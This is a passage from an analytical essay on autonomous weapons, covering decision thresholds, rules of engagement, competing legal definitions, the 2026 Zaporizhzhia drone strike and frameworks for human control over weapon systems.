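| 0.32 | 680 | 32 | 8.4 | Evade |
| 0.85 | 150 | 85 | 19 | Evade |
| 0.95 | 50 | 95 | 21 | Evade |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 21.8 | Attack |

In the earlier example with 50 rocket launchers among 10,000 other objects, 32 per cent of the alarms were correct. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, 85 per cent of the alarms from the simulated weapon's classifier are correct. With the harms weighted this way, an alarm in either case would not justify an attack by itself.

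If the ship has no crew and losing it counts as a loss of 10 instead of 100, the attack threshold rises to 0.996, and the ship should wait until p reaches 0.25. At the attack threshold, about one attack in 250 would hit something harmless, compared with one in 46 for the crewed ship.

"Waiting" here means letting the object approach and hoping it does no harm. A short wait that produces better evidence is much more valuable. At p = 0.95, the best immediate choice has an expected loss of 21. If a few more seconds of watching established whether the object was an enemy and still left time to attack, the expected loss would fall to almost nothing, because the ship would fire only at a real enemy.

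### Who sets the costs, and what they leave out

The numbers above are invented, and real ones would come from several levels of command. In the United States, the rules of engagement contain guidance from the president, the defence secretary and subordinate commanders. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) describes them as combining national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. Engineers must turn this guidance into settings, some of which crews may adjust. If a commander sets the weights before launch, investigators can later hold him or her to that choice.

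If someone lowers the penalty the machine assigns to a wrongful attack from 1,000 to 100, the attack threshold falls from 0.978 to 0.82. The alarm that is correct 85 per cent of the time now triggers an attack, although the sensor and the object have not changed.

Distinction, the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets, does not fit into such a calculation. Suppose the ship is an aircraft carrier with thousands of people on board, and failing to stop an attack on it has a cost of 100,000. With all the other costs unchanged, attacking becomes the best choice once p exceeds 0.048. Just above that point, about 19 out of 20 attacks would hit something harmless. The law does not permit defending the ship this way. Whoever attacks must still verify the target and, under Additional Protocol I, must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A designer could forbid attacks below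 some minimum probability whatever is at stake, but that would be a fixed rule added to the cost calculation, not a result of it.

Proportionality is a separate problem because it applies even when p is 1. The example assigns a cost of zero to an attack on a real enemy, although the blast or falling debris may kill people nearby. A designer could add a cost for each expected civilian death, but the military advantage to be weighed against those deaths changes with the battle. American forces have used a set number, the non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adopts as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm when it tests language models on targeting decisions. An attack below that number can still be excessive if the target has little military value. *Red Lines* also interprets Article 57 of the protocol as requiring humans to plan and decide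 on an attack.

Writing down the weight given to each possible loss still has some value, because a lawyer can object to it beforehand. A frightened crew also weighs its own safety against the risk of killing a stranger, but nobody can inspect the weights it uses. This is a reason to use the calculation as one check on a decision, but a low expected loss does not make an attack lawful.

### Ship defences and the seconds available

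The time a ship has to respond is the distance at which it detects an object divided by the object's speed. A missile detected at 15 kilometres leaves 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and 17 seconds at 900. Britain's Rapier air defence system took 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. If an officer needs another 10 seconds to study the screen and approve the launch, the defending missile leaves after 16 seconds. By then the slower attacking missile is still about 10 kilometres away, but the faster one is only 600 metres away and will almost certainly get through.

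Late detection can also change the best choice. Once a missile is too close to evade, the ship can only attack or wait, and the attack threshold in the example drops from 0.978 to 0.91. At p = 0.95, the best choice therefore changes from evading to attacking within a few seconds, even though the evidence is the same.

With so little time, the system's default matters more than the operator's formal authority. If the operator does nothing, a ship with a human in the loop holds its fire, while a ship with a human on the loop shoots. The Phalanx has a version of each arrangement. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the program picks the target, fires, and checks whether the target has been destroyed. Boulanin and Verbruggen think close-in guns probably run with a human on the loop as standard, because these guns are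 the last line of defence, but they found too little public information on the rules governing particular systems to be sure.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to respond to. Two years later, the SIPRI survey found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, though its broader category included semi-automatic systems.

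Several missiles may also arrive together, and the crew must then divide those 17 seconds among them. Aegis, the radar and weapons control system on many American and allied warships, addresses this problem among others. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as an automated system covering everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, crews use the full automatic mode only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, which leave the least time and are hard to mistake for an airliner.

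Public accounts of the Aegis modes vary in quality. An unsigned web page, *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, calls the automatic mode "Auto Special" and claims that it engages every detected threat without human authorisation when there is no time to ask. It also describes the 1988 *Vincennes* disaster as misidentification by an autonomous weapon, which contradicts the better-documented account in the SIPRI survey. Aegis correctly reported that the Iranian airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, believed that the airliner was descending towards them and decided to fire.

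The argument from speed is strong for missiles, but it is spreading to other decisions. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's version of the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A parked rocket launcher may drive off or fire, so there is reason to hurry, but the people watching it usually have minutes to decide, unlike those facing a missile approaching at 900 metres per second.

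### Active protection and sentry guns

Armoured vehicles have even less time to react than ships. An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile by radar, heat or ultraviolet light, predicts its path, and fires small rockets or a shotgun-like blast at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. No person could approve each shot at that speed, and all 17 models in the survey were designed to work without that approval. The crew can switch the system on or off and override it if something goes wrong.

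The object in these cases is nearly always hostile, so the main danger is to people nearby. Many systems use explosive rounds, and a soldier walking beside the tank may be closer to the blast than the crew inside. The American military hesitated over the technology partly for this reason. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The system reportedly caused no civilian casualties. But such systems had seen little combat by the time of the survey, and few details of the rules for their use are public.

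Sentry guns have much more time, because their targets are people on foot. The South Korean Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, and someone walking would take about half an hour to reach the gun from there. An intruder may start shooting long before that, but there is usually time to issue a warning, wait for an answer and call an operator. The manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed the gun to do everything itself, including warning people by loudspeaker, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The gun now has modes with a human in, on or out of the loop. DODAAM says that all its customers have chosen the human-in-the-loop mode, in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire.

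Reports conflict on whether the better-known SGR-A1, which Samsung and Korea University developed for the border with North Korea, could fire on its own. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University reported that either a soldier or the robot itself, in a fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. In 2010 a Samsung spokesman denied that it could fire automatically at the people it detected. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree with Samsung. They write that the gun could only alert an operator, who then spoke to the intruder over the audio link and decided whether to shoot, and that each gun needed at least one operator and one commander.

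It is also unclear where the gun was used. News reports from 2010 placed it in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The SIPRI survey states that it was never fielded there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone, and that South Korea tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. The project was secret, so outsiders cannot settle either dispute with confidence. No available evidence shows that an SGR-A1 ever fired at anyone without an operator's decision.

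Lawyers also disagree about whether a sentry gun could lawfully fire by itself. Some argue that it never could, because it cannot tell soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality. Others think it could in a place where commanders can reasonably expect no civilians, such as the Demilitarized Zone. The second view relies on location to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so it fails when a refugee or a lost farmer enters the zone.

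### Self-defence with nobody on board

American standing rules of engagement give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If a fire-control radar, the kind that guides missiles, locks onto a crewed aircraft, the pilot may be entitled to destroy the radar. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Lin (2016) asked whether the operator of an armed drone could do the same and left the question open.

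Klein, a US Navy officer writing in the early 2000s, argued in *The Problematic Nexus* that an aircraft without a crew generally has no inherent right to shoot back, even at a missile site that has just fired at it, because the "self" in unit self-defence means people. He accepted that others might disagree and allowed two exceptions. Leaders could designate an aircraft as a national asset because of its strategic value, or as equipment essential to the mission, and the military could then use force to protect it.

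The disagreement depends partly on what unit self-defence is. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) gives several possible readings. In one, it is a limited share of the state's own right of self-defence, delegated down the chain of command, which could cover a state's drone as well as its soldiers. In another, it is a reminder that criminal law allows people to defend themselves and others, and a drone isn't a person. Gaston's *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) describes how American forces since 2001 have relied on individual and unit self-defence much more widely than before, even to justify drone strikes far from any active battlefield, though the legal basis for this is disputed. That is a reason to be careful with the broader reading, because if machines count as part of the "self", a government could send a drone into a tense area and treat a threat to the drone as permission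 to strike.

During a war, forces may attack an enemy missile site whether or not it threatens anyone at that moment, because it is a military objective. The same rules apply if the attack is made in self-defence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* points out that Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or defence", so a machine that fires back must still comply with distinction and proportionality.

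The claim matters in peacetime, especially at sea, where uncrewed vessels may meet foreign patrols. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be "manned by a crew". SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an opinion piece from a Chinese think tank, objects to an American handbook that would class uncrewed craft as warships and so make them immune from other states' authority. If China rejects that status and the United States insists on it, the two may disagree over whether a patrol that picks up an uncrewed vessel has recovered a piece of equipment or attacked a warship.

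The best argument for letting uncrewed machines defend themselves is that people may depend on them. If a surveillance drone is the only thing that can warn a convoy of an ambush, shooting it down endangers the convoy's soldiers. In the worked example, its loss might then count as 100 again rather than 10, and the attack threshold would return to 0.978. Another argument is that an enemy might capture a drone and use its weapons, but there are ways to prevent this without shooting at anyone. *Humanitarian Algorithms* includes rules under which a weapon that can no longer move disables its own armament if civilians reach it, or destroys itself if the enemy does.

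A machine without a crew can take risks that nobody would ask of a pilot. Klein recalls that during the Kosovo war the rules kept aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect them from ground fire, and crews often could not identify what was below. In one case they bombed what they took for a column of troops and killed many refugees. He recommends that uncrewed aircraft generally fly lower to see their targets better, unless an aircraft is too valuable to lose. A drone that fires at every apparent threat to itself wastes this advantage. The danger of being killed can excuse a pilot's hasty mistake, but a drone's owner stood to lose only equipment.

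The risk to people depends largely on what the machine shoots at. Intercepting a missile over open water poses little risk to people, but firing at the place it came from may kill the launcher's crew and anyone living nearby. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive makes a similar distinction. It waives the usual approval by senior officials for operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided they attack only materiel and not people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote in Breaking Defense that this exemption, which was new in 2023, makes it easier to develop an armed robot.

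The exemption for uncrewed platforms is also looser than the one for crewed platforms and bases, which applies only when the system is intercepting a time-critical attack or one meant to overwhelm the defences. Uncrewed platforms have no such condition, although their owners have less reason to hurry. The restriction to "materiel" doesn't guarantee that nobody will be hurt, because the term can include a crewed launcher. These provisions may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

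Even when no crew is at risk, there is a fairly good case for intercepting missiles automatically, as long as the surroundings are clear. Automatic return fire at people is hard to justify, because the machine can usually retreat, call an operator or accept the loss. At least one existing system, Trophy, puts people's safety ahead of the vehicle's in this way. Published details suggest that when Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. This leaves the vehicle unprotected but prevents the system from firing explosives near people whom no operator can see.

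## When a military system counts as an autonomous weapon

Any special rule for autonomous weapons, whether a ban or a stricter testing requirement, needs a definition of the weapons it covers. If the definition includes every machine that can select and attack a target, the rule covers ship defence guns that navies have used since 1980. If the definition also requires that the machine understand its commander's intentions, the rule may not cover any weapon now in service.

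### What each definition makes decisive

The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, because the classification depends on who selects the target. Weapons meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected are classed as semi-autonomous. A homing missile, for example, is semi-autonomous if a pilot has selected the aircraft it is meant to hit.

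The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same test. Its current definition, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". This short definition has no exception for target groups. According to Outlook India (2026), the ICRC means weapons that compare sensor readings with a target profile. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, describes a similar sequence of sensing, analysis and force without human involvement. People who switch on such a weapon know the profile but may not know which object will match it.

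*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this approach predominant. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood call it the standard view and contrast it with "demanding" definitions that require more of the machine.

In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, it said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, a promise that was easy to keep under such a demanding definition. The ministry replaced the document in 2022 and adopted a less demanding definition, though Lundgren and Wood still consider it narrower than the American one. Language models that turn a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for drones make the 2017 definition seem easier to meet than it did then, but people would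 dispute whether such models understand anything.

Taddeo and Blanchard proposed another demanding definition in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the condition a program is in, such as "searching" or "tracking", and transition rules determine when it moves from one state to another. The agent may also be able to change these rules, as a machine that keeps learning in the field would, but this is not required. Someone must have deployed the agent to exert physical force, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack" its target unaided, though humans may supervise it.

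### The definition agreed in Geneva in 2026

The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a definition in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries were involved. The group's Dutch chair later told diplomats that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called the definition a "characterization" and said the group had tried to make it last. The definition is not yet binding, and Turkey stated at the group's closing session that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

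Lundgren and Wood quote the group's report, in which a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system" and "in a way that results in loss of life".

This definition adds identification and death to the American one. Because it uses "and" before "engaging", it seems to exclude a weapon if a person identifies the object and the machine does the rest, whereas "or" would include it. Sari, who follows the group's debates over wide and narrow readings of these verbs, thinks the words joining them have received too much weight. He would look instead at how the operator and the machine divide the work.

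States had been arguing for at least a year about how deaths should affect the definition. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, quotes part of an earlier draft on weapons and loss of life. The quoted part ends "does not exclude it from this characterization", which suggests that a weapon used without killing anyone would still have counted. The chair's draft of June 2026, as Sari quotes it, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target", in a sentence that did not mention deaths.

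The phrase in the agreed text has two possible meanings. If it covers every weapon whose attack could kill someone, it excludes very little. Lundgren and Wood point out that even a system built only to shoot down missiles may kill people when the debris falls on a town. If it covers only weapons designed to kill, it excludes most ship defence guns, and a manufacturer could argue that it also excludes a drone built to destroy fuel tanks. A government that wants to keep a weapon outside future rules therefore has reason to prefer the second meaning.

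### Too broad and too demanding

Lundgren and Wood's main complaint about the standard view is that it is too broad. It puts landmines and missile interceptors in the same category as a future machine that hunts people through a city, so a conclusion about one may be false of another. They add that it might cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda, because it selects and engages targets. This example stretches the word "weapon". The official definitions Sari collects from Australia, the United States and several European countries all rest on a capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy, which a persuasive message lacks.

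They also find two faults in the wording. The definition ought to specify machines, because dogs and soldiers also select and engage targets without further input. The word "can" might also exclude broken weapons, since a drone with a failed camera cannot select anything until someone repairs it. A court is unlikely to class a soldier as a weapon system, but the word "can" could cause problems for an inspector who finds drones stored without their cameras.

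Critics object that the old British definition served a political purpose by letting a government reject autonomous weapons while keeping or developing machines that most other people would call autonomous weapons.

They make several arguments against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. They think "agent" implies someone who can take responsibility for a choice, which would limit the category to science fiction, but engineers routinely use the word for any program that senses and acts towards a goal. They also object, correctly, that "kinetic force" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks, though a treaty on lethal weapons might reasonably do the same. Their argument about purpose is better. Under the definition, a missile-armed drone that can attack by itself stops being an autonomous weapon whenever its owner sends it out only to film, and becomes one again if someone switches it to strike mode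 in mid-flight. This is a problem for a lawyer who reviews the drone before the army buys it, because the lawyer cannot know every mission it will fly.

Finally, Lundgren and Wood accuse Taddeo and Blanchard of settling the legal question by definition. A weapon that keeps learning after its tests may behave in untested ways. They argue that such a weapon could not pass the review required by Article 36, and that its unpredictable effects would breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If every autonomous weapon were like this, a total ban would follow without further argument.

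This criticism goes too far, because Taddeo and Blanchard's wording makes the ability to change rules optional, and ordinary software changes its internal states all the time. The program in a ship defence gun does so when it switches from searching to tracking. On that reading, the definition covers many weapons that armed forces already use, without implying that any of them is wrong to use. But the phrase about internal states was supposed to separate autonomous machines from merely automatic ones, and read this way it excludes little more than mines and tripwires.

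### A base definition with slots

Lundgren and Wood conclude that no single definition will suit every purpose. They propose a base definition to which lawyers, officers or researchers add the details their task requires. The base definition should not prejudge later moral and legal debates, and it should not depend on whether such weapons exist yet or on what people use them for.

It covers machine-based weapon systems that, if functioning properly and once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" removes the dogs and soldiers, and "if functioning properly" keeps the broken drone in. The writer of a rule then fills in slots, of which four matter most:

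- Level of autonomy: how independently the machine works, and whether it can alter its own program.
- Functions: which steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage, the machine performs.
- Target class: people or objects.
- Lethality: whether the designers meant the weapon to kill. Lundgren and Wood contrast "lethal" with "less lethal", because almost any weapon may kill someone in practice.

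Other slots cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyberattack and propaganda.

In these terms, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is a supervised weapon against objects, with autonomy from detection to damage assessment. A sentry gun that fired without human approval could be described in much the same way, except that its targets would be people. A lawmaker could permit the Phalanx and forbid the sentry gun without having to decide that only one of them is autonomous.

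One objection is that a treaty needs a fixed boundary. A state has to know which of its weapons it must modify or give up, and other states need to judge whether it has complied. If each party completed the definition for itself, it could exclude its own weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC treats the definition in the UN draft as the basis for every later provision and urges states not to narrow it.

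Lundgren and Wood can reply that the base definition supplies the boundary and the slots help with particular rules. The ICRC's own proposals work in much this way. They accept the draft's broad category and add two provisions. One would ban any weapon in the category whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are still military objects when the weapon arrives, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. According to Reaching Critical Will, many delegations also wanted a broad definition, with the prohibitions set out elsewhere. Slots can therefore work in a treaty if the parties write the entries into the text rather than leaving them to each reader.

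When Lundgren and Wood add the functions slot, they replace "identify, select, and engage targets" with whatever functions the writer lists. If the writer lists only tracking, a drone that follows a vehicle chosen by a person fits the refined definition of an autonomous weapon system, although it doesn't fit the base definition. Keeping the three original verbs in every version would solve this. Lundgren and Wood also give no scale for the level of autonomy, so two ministries could both write "level 3" and mean different things.

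### Seven cases under six definitions

The table applies the wording of each definition to the same seven cases, ignoring any exemptions governments might grant in other provisions. The anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals. The loitering munition hunts radars, as the Harpy does. The reconnaissance drone could find and attack targets unaided, but on this flight it is ordered only to film.

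| Case | Pentagon | Red Cross | Britain, 2017 | Taddeo and Blanchard | UN group, 2026 | Lundgren and Wood's base definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | No | No: it does not adapt to reach a goal | Doubtful: a pressure switch hardly identifies anything | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Anti-radiation missile | If it picks the radar | If it picks the radar | No | Yes | If it picks the radar | If it picks the radar |
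| Ship defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "loss of life" | Yes |
| Loitering munition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if an attack can kill the radar's crew | Yes |
| Drone that homes in after a human locks on | No: semi-autonomous | No | No | Yes: attacking unaided is enough | No | No |
| Armed drone on reconnaissance | Yes | Probably | No | Not on this flight | Yes | Yes |
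| Target-recommending software | No | No | No | No | No | No |

When a weapon has more than one mode, whether it counts as autonomous can depend on how people use it. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles among the weapons that the standard view covers, but a pilot may fire one at a radar that the crew has already located, in which case a person has picked the target. Heller (2023) counts Russia's Lancet drone among autonomous weapons already in use, and describes it as circling an area before it engages a "preselected" target without human intervention. If an operator preselected that one target, the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous.

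Because of the "or" in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, the drone that homes in on a vehicle after a human locks on counts as an autonomous weapon. A person has chosen the vehicle, but the drone attacks it without further help. Taddeo and Blanchard probably did not intend this, since it would make a large share of modern guided missiles autonomous weapons. Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude these weapons, along with any others for which a person still identifies the target.

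All six definitions leave out software that only recommends targets. Sari explains that this is because the software produces an assessment, which at least one person must act on before an attack. He cites the Israeli system Habsora, which reportedly checks, for example, whether a suspicious telephone is at a certain address before it alerts an analyst. The exclusion follows from the meaning of "weapon" and doesn't depend on how carefully the person decides, so the software stays outside every definition in the table even if an officer only glances at each recommendation before approving it.

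### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svyrin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency initially reported two deaths and nine injuries.

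The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. According to a detailed Romanian retelling, Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, the newspaper relied on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once there, its software picked the exact object, most likely the propane tanks.

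The physical evidence consists of hardware and code. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia, in drones used against Zaporizhzhia. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the Times's reporters saw two drones containing such computers that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in a photograph was its product. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) shows a similar module from a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian drone. The drones had no antennas for remote control. The module that the Ukrainians examined was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images and the program stored on it. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed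 three*, also reports that the object-recognition code was still readable.

These findings support the conclusion to different degrees:

- The computer shows that a drone could run image recognition. It does not show what the software did, because students and start-up companies use the same module, which costs a few hundred dollars.
- Without an antenna, a pilot could hardly have steered the drone by radio. But a drone that follows a route stored before launch doesn't need one either, as Rzeczpospolita notes.
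- The code is much stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts took it to mean that the system had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, propane tanks among them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a tool trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects.
- That this software chose the propane tanks on 6 July is an inference. The drone never reached them, so the point of impact does not reveal its aim. A drone flying to the stored coordinates of the station might have hit the same wall.

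If the readable module came from one of the unexploded drones, investigators also had to assume that the drone that killed three people carried the same program. A flight log or video from that drone would be better evidence. The people who examined the wreckage work for one side in the war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The evidence makes it likely that Russia is testing drones that pick out objects for themselves, but it is weaker on what happened in the last seconds of the fatal flight.

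Some later accounts drop these qualifications. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous" in its headline. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, states as fact that operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. By contrast, Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports Bondar's view that the technology does not make a drone autonomous at every stage of an operation.

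### What "selecting the target" could mean there

If the reported account is right, people chose the petrol station and the software chose a tank. Whether the drone selected its target then depends on whether the target was the station or the tank.

If the target was the station, people selected it and the software only chose where to strike it, so the drone was not an autonomous weapon under the standard definition. Many guided weapons similarly steer towards a particular part of a building or ship. If the target was the tank, nobody had selected that particular object before launch, so the drone was an autonomous weapon under the same definition.

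Sari describes a more general version of the problem. People normally choose a category of target, such as enemy vehicles or propane tanks, and the autonomous weapon finds a member of it. If "selecting" includes choosing the category, people always share in the selection, and almost no weapon would meet the standard definition, which requires selecting targets without human intervention. If "selecting" means only finding the member, the machine does select the target, but calling this selection obscures how much people had already decided. Castellanos-Jankiewicz applies the second meaning to Zaporizhzhia when he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He leaves out that they had reportedly also selected the place.

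The Pentagon's class of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by an operator. Work's 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS describes older American munitions of this sort. A carrier releases several smaller munitions over a group of targets that people have selected, and each one then picks its own target within the group. The tanks at one petrol station could count as such a group, which would make the drone that commentators present as the arrival of autonomous killing semi-autonomous under American policy. The ICRC's definition would probably still include the drone, as would the UN's, unless "loss of life" in the UN definition refers only to weapons designed to kill people.

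It would help to know what the drone would have done if it had found no tank at the station. People had effectively chosen the target if the drone was programmed to fly into the station anyway. If it would instead have flown on until it recognised a tank or a vehicle somewhere else, they had chosen only a category of target and a place to start looking. The software's instructions for that situation would be more informative than the word "autonomous", and a lawyer could record them in Lundgren and Wood's functions slot.

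The distinction affects when the attacker must verify the target. An operator who picks a particular object must establish before launch that it is a military objective. When a machine looks for a member of a category, Sari argues that nobody can complete this duty at launch, because the duty concerns the actual object that the weapon will hit. In Zaporizhzhia the operators reportedly knew which petrol station they were sending the drone to, so they could have checked whether it served any military purpose and which people and buildings were nearby, whatever the software did afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, they might also have died this way if a person had picked out the tank before launch.

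## What control a human keeps over a single system

An operator may be able to choose a weapon's target, monitor where the weapon is heading or call off the attack without being able to do all three. For example, an operator who chose the target carefully may have no way to abort when a bus pulls up beside it, while one with a working abort button may not know that the weapon is heading for the wrong lorry. These kinds of control are easiest to tell apart with one operator and one weapon, such as a loitering munition that circles over a road, looks for rocket launchers and dives on them.

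With an operator in the loop, the system can't attack without the operator's approval. If the operator is unsure, distracted or cut off by jamming, there is no attack, and a farm lorry that looked like a launcher survives. Requiring approval doesn't ensure that the operator has judged the target, because a person can approve a strike after a glance at a label.

When a human operator is "on the loop", the system attacks unless the operator stops it, so an operator who falls asleep or loses the link in effect consents to the attack. The veto protects a farm lorry mistaken for a military target only if the operator notices the error, doubts the machine and reacts before impact.

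When no human is in the loop, control ends at launch. Whoever launches the munition can first confine it to a stretch of road that only military vehicles use, but that choice relies on information that may be out of date an hour later.

The power to approve an attack is separate from the power to recall it. A Patriot crew can abort its missile in flight, but a soldier who fires an unguided rocket has no control over it after launch.

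### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. In the version that later became standard, it runs as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
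4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

At level 5 a human is in the loop and the system acts only if the human approves, whereas at level 6 a human is on the loop and the system acts unless the human stops it.

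A single level of automation cannot describe a weapon that navigates by itself but needs human approval to attack. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table applies this scheme to the loitering munition in three modes. It gives numbers only for choosing an action, because the ten-level scale fits that function best.

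| Function | What the munition does | Approval mode | Veto mode | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Flies a search pattern and points its camera | High | High | High |
| Analysing information | Labels an object "launcher" and ranks it | High | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Settles whether to dive, and on what | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Carrying it out | Steers itself into the target | High | High | High |

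Only one row changes between the modes. Even in approval mode, the operator's decision depends on the munition's own label and whatever pictures its camera took. A designer who wants a more independent check could automate less of the analysis, for instance by showing the video without a label and asking the operator to identify the vehicle. This takes longer but gives the operator their own basis for disagreeing.

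The last column applies only if the munition continues its attack after losing its link. If it is programmed to break off instead, it stays at level 5, and jamming prevents the strike. Human control therefore depends as much on what a weapon does when it loses contact as on the mode its operator selected.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to choose each level of automation by its effect on the operator's workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They were more willing to automate the handling of information than decisions with dangerous consequences. Their scheme does not measure how much time the operator has or how well the operator understands the system, so two weapons at level 5 can offer very different degrees of control.

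### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgement

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it criticised British policy on autonomous weapons and called for such control over individual attacks. The phrase rests on two ideas that most governments accept. A weapon should not apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not meaningfully control the weapon. Roff and Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, said that meaningful control also requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

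The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. Applied to a weapon, the theory sets two conditions.

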